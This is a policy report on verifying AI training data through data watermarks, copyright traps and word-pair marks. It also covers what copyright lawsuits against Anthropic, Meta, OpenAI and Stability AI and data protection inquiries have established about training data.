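Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, estimated how often such a string has to occur to be detectable. They used hashes, which look like random strings of digits and letters and are common in StackExchange posts. They compared the loss of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, on hashes from its training data with its loss on fresh random strings. At a 5% false positive rate, they could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least 90 times. One hash of 128 characters was more than ten standard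 deviations from the random strings after 12 occurrences, while hashes of 32 characters gave a strong signal only after more than 100. Two long hashes with many occurrences gave weak signals because most of their copies were in a single document, so an owner should spread a mark across many documents.

### Random strings and lookalike letters

Wei and colleagues also planted marks themselves, training small models on text in which a group of documents ended with the same random string. The signal grew as they marked more documents, but gained little beyond about 200. Longer strings worked better because the loss is averaged over more characters, so it varies less among the unused strings and the planted one stands out. The signal weakened as the researchers added unmarked training data, but hardly changed when they enlarged the model as well. These experiments used at most 12 billion tokens,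 while a commercial corpus has trillions.

A random string at the end of an article is easy to see. The second mark replaces ordinary letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". A secret key determines which letters to replace in each word. Readers notice nothing, but a tokenizer cuts the altered words into unusual pieces, and a model trained on them learns those pieces. This mark was about as strong as a random string of 20 characters. Unlike random strings, however, these marks weaken one another when several owners use the method. Most words have only a few possible spellings, so with enough owners a model will have trained on nearly all of them.

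### Copyright traps

Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to their maps to recognise copies. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues tried the same idea on a language model. They generated passages of nonsense that resembled ordinary prose, inserted each one repeatedly into a different public-domain book, and added the books to the training data of CroissantLLM. This model has 1.3 billion weights and processed 3 trillion tokens in training, so it memorises little. Two existing membership tests, applied to books without traps, scored AUCs of 0.51 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

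The best test on the traps divided CroissantLLM's loss by another model's loss on the same passage. It produced these AUCs:

| Copies in the book | 25-token trap | 50-token trap | 100-token trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

Traps made of less predictable text were easier to detect, with AUCs of about 0.8, compared with 0.65 for the most predictable ones. Even so, only long traps repeated a thousand times were useful. A thousand copies of a 100-token trap would double the length of an average book in the study, which few novelists would accept. A news site could hide the copies in the code of its web pages, where readers do not see them. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that Common Crawl's crawler software collects text hidden this way.

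An AUC of 0.75 is too low to accuse a developer over one book, but a publisher could pool evidence from many trapped books. Under the ideal conditions assumed earlier for pooled tests, about 22 books would be enough to catch 90% of cases at a 0.1% false positive rate. Because the publisher generates the traps at random, it can generate as many unused ones as it needs for comparison.

BLOOM's hashes needed far fewer copies than these traps, probably because BLOOM had about a thousand times more weights per token of training data. Large commercial models likely fall in between, but nobody outside the companies knows where.

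A common form of deduplication removes any stretch of 50 or more tokens that occurs twice, so a developer can easily delete repeated traps by accident. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, avoided this by making each copy slightly different. They fine-tuned CroissantLLM on books that each contained ten copies of a 100-token trap. The AUC was 0.90 with identical copies, 0.87 when they changed four random tokens in each copy, and 0.59 with a single copy. When they spaced the four changes evenly, the AUC was 0.86 and the longest stretch shared between copies averaged 41 tokens, below the 50-token limit.

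*The mosaic memory of large language models*, a later study by Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), found the same effect in four other models. A copy with a tenth of its tokens replaced increased memorisation by 60% to 65% as much as an exact copy did, and a copy with half replaced by 13% to 19% as much. Both studies continued training existing models, so they do not show how well altered traps survive a full pre-training run.

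### Word-choice watermarks

A subtler mark changes which words the text uses. The owner has a language model rewrite the documents, slightly favouring words on a "green" list over those on a "red" list. A secret key determines how the vocabulary is split between the two lists at each position. To test a suspect model, the owner feeds it text and counts how often it predicts a green word next. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains that this count follows a known binomial distribution if the developer never trained on the marked text, provided that the watermark acts on each token separately. If half the words are green, a model that never trained on the marked text should predict about 5,000 green words in 10,000, with a standard deviation of 50. A count of 5,200 or more would arise by chance about three times in 100,000. Researchers call such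 text "radioactive" because its mark passes into models trained on it. The same can happen when a model's own output carries a watermark.

Counting a model's predictions requires access to more than its ordinary answers. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) instead tests only the text a model generates. It scores the positions where several words would fit about equally well, because fine-tuning changes a model's preferences most there. *LexiMark* (2025) replaces selected words with rarer synonyms and reports better detection than earlier marks, in both fine-tuning and further pre-training.

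Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, mark a benchmark by making chosen pairs of words occur together more often than usual. The procedure has four steps:

1. The owner draws 250 word pairs at random from the many pairs that fairly common words can form.
2. A language model edits the questions lightly so that these pairs appear together more often, without changing the meaning.
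3. The tester asks the suspect model to write 20,000 questions and records which pairs appear together unusually often.
4. The tester compares the number of secret pairs among them with the number expected from a random draw.

If 2% of all pairs appeared together unusually often, a random set of 250 would include about five of them. Fewer than one in a million such sets would include 20. This guarantee against false positives depends only on the random choice of pairs, so it holds whatever the model's design or training. Huang and colleagues found that STAMP, a rival method that compares a model's loss on the released version with its loss on unreleased rewrites, could produce more false positives than its stated rate.

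They fine-tuned four models with 2 to 9 billion weights on each of three marked benchmarks, repeating each combination five times. At a 5% false positive rate, their test detected 58 of the 60 runs. TRACE detected 36, and a version of the green-list test that uses only generated text detected 10. The word-pair mark still worked when marked text made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning data. These are good results for post-training, where benchmark questions are most likely to be misused. They did not test pre-training, where a thousand questions among trillions of tokens would leave a far weaker trace.

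### Radioactive images

Researchers studying text watermarks borrowed the term "radioactive" from work on images. Sablayrolles and colleagues showed in 2020 that small changes to pictures can reveal whether a developer trained an image classifier on them. A classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers, or a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The owner of the pictures picks a random direction in that space for each category, such as "dog", and imperceptibly alters the dog pictures to shift their points that way. A classifier trained on them tends to use that direction to recognise dogs.

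The owner can then measure how closely the classifier's weights for "dog" align with the secret direction. As with the text marks, the owner can calculate the false-positive rate because the direction was chosen at random. In 512 dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. The cosine of the angle between them has a standard deviation of about 0.044, so a value of 0.2 or more would occur by chance only about three times in a million.

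### How marks fail

Ordinary data cleaning removes some marks. Meeus and colleagues found that their traps, which look like prose, were not removed by filters based on simple rules or on how predictable the text is. Random strings are easier to spot, and a developer can convert lookalike letters back to normal ones in a single pass. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that an informed and motivated developer could remove even their altered traps.

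Paraphrasing does more damage than light editing. If a developer has a model rewrite web pages before training, the rewriting will usually remove any meaningless string, and the 2026 mosaic study found that models retain paraphrases mainly through the words they share with the original. The word-pair mark lost only a little strength when Huang and colleagues deleted words, swapped synonyms or inserted emoji in 20% to 30% of the text, but a thorough rewrite could change far more of it.

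Access is another obstacle, because tests on random strings and traps require the model's loss. Marks that can be detected from the model's answers alone have been shown to work mostly in fine-tuning, where the marked data is a large share of the total. By contrast, no single owner supplies close to 5% of a pre-training corpus.

Marking also comes too late for data that a developer already holds. If a newspaper marks its archive today, old copies in Common Crawl and pirated collections will stay unmarked, so developers could keep training on them for years without any mark to detect.

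### Seeding controlled datasets

Wei and colleagues point to a proposed public trust for managing openly available data, and suggest that watermarks could help it check which models trained on that data. The same approach could support an agreement between states that restricts a hazardous dataset. A custodian would give each authorised laboratory a copy with its own secret marks, and give all the parties hashes of those marks and of the candidate marks it did not use. The agreement could require developers to let the custodian measure their models' loss, which would remove the access problem.

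The custodian would run many tests, so it would need a strict threshold. Checking 50 marked copies against 100 models takes 5,000 tests, and a false positive rate of 0.1% would lead to about five false accusations. If the custodian instead compared each copy's real mark with a million unused candidates, and made an accusation only when the real mark ranked first, the expected number of false accusations would fall to 0.005.

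A positive result would then be strong evidence that the model had trained on text carrying that mark, and would show which laboratory's copy the text came from. It would not show that the developer knew, because someone might have leaked the copy onto a website that the developer's crawler collected. A hostile state that discovered the mark could post it on thousands of web pages to incriminate a rival, so the custodian would have to keep the marks secret from the laboratories too. That would be difficult if two laboratories could find the marks by comparing their copies. The result also would not show how much of the dataset the developer used or whether the model learned anything dangerous from it.

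A negative result would be much less informative. Suppose the parties think there is a 10% chance that a developer used the dataset, and the test detects 70% of such cases. A negative result would lower the chance to about 3%. But that detection rate applies to a developer that trained on the marked files unaltered. A state that deliberately broke the agreement would try to strip the marks first, for example by converting the files to another format or paraphrasing the text. If it succeeded, the test would almost never detect the violation, and a negative result would leave the estimate close to 10%. The developer might also have used a copy made before the custodian began marking, or found the same information in papers that no custodian controls. A negative result therefore cannot establish an exclusion claim, even about the seeded dataset.

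## Copyright lawsuits and what they have established about training data

A court can order a developer to hand over evidence of what its model was trained on, which outside testers can only infer. In American civil cases, each side must give the other relevant documents before trial, a process called discovery. Lawyers can also send written questions and take depositions, in which they question the other side's employees under oath. Copyright owners have used these powers in dozens of cases against AI developers. Most of the American cases will probably depend on whether training is "fair use", an exception to copyright, and the first two judges to consider that question disagreed, according to The Straits Times' *US government backs OpenAI in New York Times copyright case*.

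Five cases have tested what claimants can establish about the data itself:

| Case | Main finding about the data | Evidence behind it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Anthropic downloaded over seven million pirated books | Records: catalogues, file hashes, staff messages | Settled; final approval in July 2026 |
| Kadrey v. Meta | Meta trained Llama on books from pirate libraries | Records, including staff messages | Hearing on a remaining claim in February 2027 |
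| New York Times v. OpenAI | No ruling yet | Records and samples of ChatGPT's output | Summary judgment pending |
| GEMA v. OpenAI | GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised song lyrics | The models' output | On appeal in Munich |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI | Stability copied Getty's pictures, but Getty could not show that it did so in the UK | Stability's admission and its witnesses | On appeal in London |

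### Inspecting the data on the developer's machines

Developers treat their training data as a trade secret, so they usually let the other side's experts read it only on machines that the developer controls. In 2024, OpenAI and a group of authors suing it in California, including Sarah Silverman, agreed on a protocol that let the authors' experts read the data in a secured room at OpenAI's offices, on a computer with no internet connection and without bringing phones or cameras. This protects the data from leaks, but the experts can run only the software allowed on that computer.

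The New York Times and other publishers searched OpenAI's training data on virtual machines that OpenAI had set up for them. In November 2024, their lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased the search results on one machine, after the publishers' team had spent more than 150 hours on the search. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the folder structure and file names that made it usable. The lawyers did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the results on purpose, and OpenAI blamed a change to the machine that the publishers had requested. A verifier can reduce this risk by keeping a copy of its queries and results where the developer cannot alter them.

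Inspection also covers only data that still exists. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed two collections of books, Books1 and Books2, totaling 67 billion tokens. OpenAI deleted both in 2022, before anyone had sued. The authors suing OpenAI believe the books came from Library Genesis, a large pirate library. OpenAI first said it had deleted the files because it no longer used them, and later claimed that attorney-client privilege protected its reasons. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce internal messages about the deletion, and OpenAI contested the order. The messages might show why OpenAI deleted the books, but the authors would still need a surviving file list or copy to establish which books the collections contained.

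### Bartz v. Anthropic

The writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. They did not allege that Claude had given any user a copy of their books, so the case rested almost entirely on Anthropic's records. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) recounts that Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded two pirate libraries, Books3 and Library Genesis, and that the company later downloaded a third, the Pirate Library Mirror. Internal messages showed that Mann and his colleagues knew the libraries were pirated. Anthropic kept the files in a central library and copied selections from it to train its models.

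The judge, William Alsup, ruled that training on the books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic was therefore liable for pirated books whether or not it had trained on them, and the authors had only to prove which books it had downloaded. How easily they could do that depended on the records that came with each library:

| Pirate library | Date of download | Files | Record of titles | Group claim allowed |
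|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books3 | Early 2021 | 196,640 | File names only | No |
| Library Genesis | June 2021 | At least 5 million | Full catalogue | Yes |
| Pirate Library Mirror | July 2022 | At least 2 million | Full catalogue | Yes |

For the two larger libraries, Anthropic had also downloaded catalogues giving each book's title, author and usually its ISBN, the standard number that identifies an edition. The Library Genesis catalogue also gave the hash of each file. According to the *Order on Class Certification* (2025) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, an expert could compute the hash of a file on Anthropic's servers and check it against the catalogue. A match shows that the file is the one the catalogue lists, but the listed title can still be wrong.

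The authors' expert, Ben Zhao, therefore proposed a way to identify books from their text:

1. Take the full text of a known book, split it into sentences, and drop any sentence shorter than ten words, since short ones often occur in many books.
2. Compute a hash of each remaining sentence, and do the same for the unknown file.
3. Count the hashes that the two have in common.
4. If the match is only partial, check whether the shared sentences are spread through the file or bunched together, which would suggest that a different book is quoting the first.
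5. Have a person read any doubtful cases.

Zhao found the authors' own books this way. Anthropic's expert disputed details, such as how many matches should be enough, but could not name a case where the method had identified a book Anthropic did not have. The method can find a copy in another file format once the text is cleaned up, but it would miss a paraphrased book, since rewording a sentence changes its hash.

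Anthropic also objected that the catalogues contained errors. An employee swore that the company had never relied on the Library Genesis catalogue to identify books, and its expert found ten files among the five million that contained no book. The expert declined to estimate whether more than 1% of the catalogue entries were wrong. Judge Alsup counted this against Anthropic because the company had all the information needed to answer.

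Nobody disputed that Anthropic had downloaded Books3, but Judge Alsup refused to let the owners of its books sue as a group because identifying the titles would have been too difficult. The collection had no catalogue. Some file names gave a title and author, but others were private shorthand such as "math". Another problem was that 1,284 files were empty and about 3,750 held only part of a book.

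Anthropic kept records of its books because it needed to remove duplicates, test how different selections affected its models, and stop Claude from reciting the books. When it stopped training on pirated copies, its models got worse, and it used the records to work out which books to buy as replacements. Other developers probably have similar reasons to keep such records, so a verifier should ask for the data-cleaning engineers' working files as well as the data itself.

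The case revealed much less about which books went into which model. Anthropic had trained on selected portions of the libraries, and at least one book by each author was among them. In discovery, Anthropic produced a spreadsheet showing the data mixes for various models, then took it back in April 2025. The dispute over it was unresolved when Judge Alsup ruled on fair use. He held the gap in the evidence against Anthropic, since a defendant who claims fair use has to prove it. The parties settled two months later, so no trial established the details.

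The settlement required Anthropic to pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 listed works. The list is far shorter than the seven million files, partly because the libraries overlapped and because the claim covered only books with an ISBN or its Amazon equivalent and a timely US copyright registration. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) records that owners had claimed 91.3% of the listed works by April 2026, with an estimated payment of $3,000 per work before costs and fees. Only owners of listed books gave up claims, which covered Anthropic's past training on those books but not Claude's outputs or anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards.

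Compelled disclosure was expensive even in this relatively quick case. The administrator expected to spend about $15 million on notifying copyright owners and processing claims. The plaintiffs' lawyers could ask for up to a quarter of the fund, or $375 million, and the court granted their request only in part. The New York Times, whose case was still in discovery, reported spending $10.8 million on AI litigation in 2024.

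Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval* reports that the settlement also requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files. This is a sensible remedy for the owners, but unless another legal duty preserves a copy, a later verifier will not be able to check Anthropic's account of its early models against the files.

### Kadrey v. Meta

In Kadrey v. Meta, thirteen authors sued Meta over its Llama models. The records left little doubt that Meta had used pirated books. The US Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* states that Meta downloaded them from "shadow libraries" (pirate libraries) after finding licensing harder than expected and giving up on it. The Authors Guild, which campaigns for authors, quotes internal messages, including one in which an employee called books the "best resources we can think of".

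According to the law firm McDermott, testers could not get Llama to reproduce more than 50 tokens (two or three sentences) of any plaintiff's text, even with prompts designed to extract it. Meta had trained Llama further to stop it from reciting books, which may explain part of the result. Someone with access only to the model might have wrongly concluded that Meta had never used the books.

Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on fair use in June 2025, but the plaintiffs, who are authors, are still pursuing a claim that Meta distributed their books. Meta used BitTorrent, a system in which people downloading a file usually upload pieces of it to one another at the same time. Whether Meta uploaded the plaintiffs' books depends on its network traffic, so no test of Llama could settle the claim. *Kadrey v. Meta gets scheduling order* (2026), from the AI lawsuit tracker ChatGPT Is Eating the World,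 lists 20 November 2026 as the end of expert discovery and 25 February 2027 as the hearing date. In June 2026, the plaintiffs asked for permission to appeal the fair use ruling early, and Meta opposed the request, according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026).

### ChatGPT's output logs

The publishers suing OpenAI wanted its training data and its output logs, which record what ChatGPT told users. OpenAI normally erases a conversation within about 30 days after a user deletes it. In May 2025, Judge Wang ordered the company to keep all logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises to users who had no part in the dispute. Its duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

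The two sides then fought over a sample of 20 million anonymised conversations. OpenAI argued that nearly all of them were irrelevant to the case and offered to search the sample itself and hand over the relevant ones. It also objected to three orders requiring it to produce conversation logs (OpenAI, 2025). On 5 January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the requirement to produce the entire sample, as Mondaq's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reports. He was satisfied that Judge Wang had weighed users' privacy properly, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

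With the whole sample, the publishers can estimate how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. If it does so in one conversation in a million, a random sample of 20 million should contain about 20 examples. If the publishers find none, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 6.7 million. If OpenAI had chosen the search terms, the publishers could not have ruled out that the search missed some examples.

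The logs are weaker evidence about the training data. A long passage in an answer may come from training, but ChatGPT can also fetch a web page and copy from it, so the publishers would need logs that show whether it had searched the web. Logs also contain only what users happened to ask for, so an article that nobody asked about will not appear. The publishers wanted more than the sample, and Belanger (2026) reported in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* that they had asked the court to sanction OpenAI and make it retrieve what could be millions of deleted chats.

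Internal messages gave the publishers a different kind of evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft director called AI scraping ‘the largest theft of labor’* reports that, in filings the court unsealed in September 2026, a researcher told OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about a "hack to get around nytimes paywall", and Brockman replied "ah nice". According to Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*, Brockman also wrote that OpenAI's models were "particularly good at predicting text of news articles". Such messages can show how staff obtained the data and what they knew about it, but not which articles OpenAI used.

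*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works. Nobody could prompt a model for each one to establish that it was used, so the publishers depend on searching the training data by web address or text. As of 2 November 2026, nearly three years after the Times sued, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, in which a judge decides issues without a trial.

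### GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, won a lawsuit over the lyrics of nine well-known songs by showing that ChatGPT reproduced them in response to simple requests. According to PwC's *LG München*, the Munich Regional Court compared the answers with the lyrics in the training data and held that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be chance. The court concluded that the weights of GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics.

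In GEMA's case against OpenAI, the lyrics were in the training data, so the models' output was needed only to prove that the models had memorised them. This mattered because the court held that Germany's exception for text and data mining covers the copying needed to assemble training data but not memorisation in the model (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). Records could have shown that the lyrics were in the data, but not that the weights had retained them.

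Models mostly memorise text that recurs often in their training data, so a songwriter whose lyrics appear on only a few pages probably couldn't get a model to reproduce them with the same prompts. HLC's case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, lists the judgment of 11 November 2025 as under appeal at Munich's Higher Regional Court.

### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures. Stability did not deny that it had copied Getty's pictures to train the model, but UK copyright law covers only copying in the UK, so Getty had to show where the training took place. According to DLA Piper (2025), Getty claimed that Stability downloaded and stored the pictures on servers or computers in the UK. Stability tried to have the claim dismissed before trial for lack of evidence, but the court let it go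 ahead.

Getty dropped the claim at the end of the trial in 2025. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* gives several reasons. Stability had kept limited records, and its complicated training process made it hard to tell what had happened where. Getty had not properly followed up leads in the documents that Stability disclosed, so it could not ask the judge to hold the gaps against Stability. Stability's witnesses also gave fairly convincing evidence that all the training had taken place on cloud servers outside the UK.

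Some versions of Stable Diffusion generated pictures with distorted copies of Getty's watermark, and the judge found limited infringement of Getty's trade marks on that basis. The distorted watermarks were strong evidence that the training data included watermarked pictures, but they could not show which country Stability had copied them in.

Getty's remaining copyright claim was that the model itself was an unlawful copy that Stability had brought into the UK. The High Court rejected the claim on 4 November 2025 because it found that the model did not store Getty's pictures. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's appeal in November 2026. Because Getty dropped the training claim, the appeal will not decide whether training a model in the UK on Getty's pictures would have been lawful.

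### Proposals to shift the burden of proof

In these cases, copyright owners had to sue before they could see any records, and a developer could benefit when records were missing. Some lawmakers have proposed a presumption that a developer used a work unless the developer proves otherwise. A bill introduced in the French Senate in December 2025 would apply this presumption once some evidence, such as how the developer built the model or what the model produces, made the use plausible. In March 2026, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a similar rule for developers that do not meet their transparency duties.

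An American bill, the TRAIN Act, would instead let copyright owners obtain the records without first suing. An owner who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on their work could ask a court clerk to issue a subpoena. The developer would have to produce copies of the works it had used or records that identified them. If it refused, the court would presume it had copied the work. Senators introduced the bill in 2024 and again in 2025.

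Developers' main objections are trade secrets and the burden of searching their data. A list of sources could help a competitor copy a data mix that took years to refine. A developer facing thousands of requests would also have to search trillions of tokens for each one, including requests from the many owners who wrongly believed it had used their work. Anthropic made a similar argument in Bartz, saying it could not count all the copies it had made even for its language models.

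The objections have some force but, judging by the lawsuits, seem manageable. Anthropic had already built tools for searching its central library, and a developer that indexes its training data once can answer later requests with little extra work. Courts can protect secrets by limiting what experts may see and repeat, as OpenAI's protocol did. A developer can also answer a question about one book without revealing its whole data mix.

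A presumption of use would be hardest on a developer that had never used the work but had kept poor records, because it would have to prove a negative. If a weak membership test were enough to trigger the presumption, innocent developers would regularly have to defend themselves, but the plaintiffs in Kadrey could not have met a requirement that the model recite a long passage. Log entries showing that a developer's crawler had copied a page would be a better trigger for online work, though they would not help an author whose book a developer took from a pirate library.

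### What other verifiers could use

A regulator could use much of the technical work from these cases without going to court, as long as it had access to the data. It could search a corpus with Zhao's sentence hashes, check files against a catalogue, and draw random samples of output. It could also require developers to keep a record of each model's data mix. Anthropic's spreadsheet shows that at least one large developer already had such a record, so requiring developers to preserve one need not cost much.

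Some of the evidence in copyright lawsuits depended on powers that many verifiers lack. Employees had to answer under oath, and judges could order the release of private messages and draw conclusions from missing answers. The risk of large damages also gave developers a reason to settle. Anthropic said it faced "inordinate pressure" because a trial could have led to more than $1 trillion in damages. The law can give regulators some of these powers.

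A treaty body would find such records much harder to obtain. Few states would let foreign inspectors read the messages of engineers working on military systems, and no judge would have authority over both sides to punish a refusal. The parties could agree in advance that missing records count as a breach, but an accidental loss would then count the same as a cover-up. They would also need answers much sooner than the courts have provided, because a state could train several new models in the three years that the New York Times has waited for a ruling.

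Each claimant in these cases also knew which title, lyric or picture to look for. A treaty body checking that a rival had excluded all dangerous biological data would have no complete list of titles to search for. None of the five cases required a developer to prove that a whole category of material was absent from its training data.

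## Data protection regulators' investigations

A data protection authority can demand a developer's records without suing the developer or first identifying a text it copied. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost any collection, storage or use of information about an identifiable living person, and a large scrape of the web is bound to contain such information.

Article 58 of the GDPR lets an authority order a company to hand over information, audit how it handles data, and enter its premises to inspect its equipment. The authority can ban the company from using the data, order it to erase the data, and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Refusing access carries the same maximum fine. The company must be able to show that it complies with the law, so an authority can find a breach from missing paperwork without establishing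 what the data contained.

### Canada and OpenAI, from complaint to decision

Canada's privacy laws give its authorities weaker sanctions, but their inquiry into OpenAI shows most clearly how an investigation proceeds. Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) records these steps:

1. In April 2023, the federal commissioner began investigating a complaint that OpenAI had collected, used and disclosed a person's information without consent.
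2. In May 2023, the commissioner closed that complaint and opened a broader investigation with the authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. It covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.
3. OpenAI answered questions in writing through its lawyers, and investigators interviewed several employees. They also asked to examine OpenAI's systems. OpenAI refused, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons.
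4. Between November 2023 and May 2024, investigators tested ChatGPT in a laboratory as ordinary users. They checked its warnings about accuracy, for example, and tried to work out whom it treated as a public figure.
5. The authorities sent OpenAI their preliminary findings, and OpenAI replied with new information and commitments.
6. The authorities published their final report on 6 May 2026, three years after the complaint.

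Everything the report establishes about the training data comes from OpenAI. The company said that more than 99% of its pre-training data came from publicly accessible websites, and that it did not screen out social media or sites aimed at children. The authorities concluded that the data must have included a great deal of personal information, some of it medical or about children. This inference is sound, because a scrape with so little filtering would almost certainly have collected such information. But the investigators never saw the data, so they could not measure how much personal information it contained.

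The regulators relied on OpenAI again when they assessed its remedy, a tool that masks names, phone numbers and similar details before training. OpenAI reported that the tool, after tuning on a small part of a public benchmark, found 98–99% of the benchmark's personal information and wrongly flagged 3–6% of other text. If a corpus contained a billion personal details, a tool that found 98% of them would miss 20 million. OpenAI also keeps the unmasked data. The federal commissioner accepted the company's evaluations and declared the complaint "conditionally resolved".

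A person can ask OpenAI whether its training data includes them, but the answer is limited and the person cannot check it. OpenAI discloses only information that it can tie to the requester, usually through an email address or phone number. For a common name, it says only whether the name appears. It told the authorities that it has no index of people and must build each search by hand.

The other authorities were less satisfied. British Columbia and Alberta found that OpenAI had not obtained consent for its scraped data and could not obtain it, and Quebec left its findings on consent and retention unresolved. In *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*, the law professor Teresa Scassa attributes the split with the western provinces to the wording of their laws, which do not recognise the "implied consent" available under federal law. OpenAI must send quarterly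 reports with corroborating evidence until it has met its commitments, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026).

### Italy's fine and its annulment

On 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach at ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban on 11 April, on condition that OpenAI made changes. It sent OpenAI two sets of written questions that year and opened formal proceedings in January 2024. On 2 November 2024 it fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign.

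The Garante found that OpenAI had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training on personal data before training began. This finding concerned OpenAI's records, so the Garante could reach it without establishing whose data the models were trained on.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's ordinary court, annulled the decision and its fine on 18 March 2026 because the wrong authority had made it. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. Ireland's authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment on 15 February 2024, so the court held that the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland. The court did not consider OpenAI's other nine objections, so it neither upheld nor rejected the finding on training. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*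 (2026) notes that the Garante had by then removed the decision from its website.

On 3 July 2026, Italy's Garante ruled against Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children* reports that the company's privacy policy said user data "may be used to train and improve" its models. The Garante accepted the company's claim that it had not begun post-training on European users' conversations when it launched in Italy, but faulted the policy for suggesting that it had. An outsider could hardly have confirmed the company's claim by questioning the chatbot.

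### Ireland, X and Meta

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for many large technology companies because they have their European headquarters there. In August 2024 the commission asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on Europeans' public posts. X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August, and made the commitment permanent in September. The commitment did not address what the posts had already contributed to Grok. In April 2025 the commission opened a formal inquiry into whether the training was lawful.

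Meta announced similar plans in May 2024 and paused them that June at the commission's request. Legal 500's *The Data Protection Commission's 2026 AI Insight Report* (2026) reports that the commission had found Meta's notices confusing and its objection form hard to use. The commission recommended that Meta filter and de-identify the data before training, and Meta eventually complied, according to ITPro's *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*. Meta began training in May 2025. The commission required Meta itself to report on how well the safeguards worked.

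Most of the commission's work on AI is less formal. Companies voluntarily show it products before launch, and it makes recommendations without certifying that a product is lawful. Between 2021 and 2025 it reviewed about 180 AI products and services this way, reading thousands of pages of company documents. About 95% launched without delay from the review. Through these reviews the commission learns early what companies plan to train on, which few other verifiers can do, but a company could hide a dataset by leaving it out of the documents.

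Companies' newest commitments to the Data Protection Commission will be hard to check. In *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools*, dated 4 December 2026, the commission announced that several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read, and had now agreed not to. The statement describes no test of whether they comply. The commission could plant canaries (unique made-up strings) in messages between test accounts and let an agent read them, but it would probably need to plant many copies before a trained model showed any trace of them.

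### Brazil and Korea

In July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to suspend training on Brazilians' personal data or face a daily fine of 50,000 reais. The ANPD objected to unclear notices, a difficult opt-out and the use of children's data. It lifted the suspension at the end of August after Meta presented a compliance plan. Meta had announced the training in its privacy policy, so the ANPD did not have to detect it.

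In 2025, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) analysed network traffic from the Chinese developer DeepSeek's app and found that it was sending data to a company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The PIPC later established that the data included what users typed, and recommended that DeepSeek have it destroyed. It also faulted DeepSeek for giving users no way to keep their prompts out of training. Traffic analysis can show that data left a phone and where it went, but not whether a developer then trained a model on it.

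### How often authorities tested anything

The table covers the seven cases above.

| Authority and company | Basis for what it established about training | Technical test by the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, OpenAI | Written answers and staff interviews | ChatGPT's answers and user settings |
| Italy, OpenAI | Written answers and a hearing | None reported |
| Italy, Character.AI | Company's account of when post-training began | None reported |
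| Ireland, X | Company's statements and court undertaking | None reported |
| Ireland, Meta | Company documents and public notices | None reported |
| Brazil, Meta | Meta's privacy policy | None reported |
| Korea, DeepSeek | Company's answers and policies | Network traffic |

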